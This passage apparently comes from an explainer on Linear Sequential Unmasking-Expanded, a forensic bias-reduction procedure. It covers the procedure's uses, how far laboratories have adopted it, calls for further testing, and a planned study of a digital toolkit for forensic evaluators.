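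Researchers have also applied LSU-E to detecting deepfake images and identifying the victims of an air crash. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that a growing number of forensic laboratories use LSU, though few have published how they do it. Adoption shows the procedure is feasible, but not that it reduces errors.

Oberlader and Verschuere call for tests with experts, tests of the whole LSU-E procedure, and tests of its individual parts, such as logging each change. They also want researchers to have assessors think aloud, which could show when a later fact begins to change an earlier judgement. The limits on revising confident marks and the cut-off ratings on the worksheet need testing too.

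Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, describe plans for about 600 licensed evaluators to use a digital version of LSU-E on mock cases. They intend to study how evaluators prioritise information and how easy the toolkit is to use. To test whether it also reduces bias in evaluators' conclusions, they would need a comparison group that received the same files without the toolkit.
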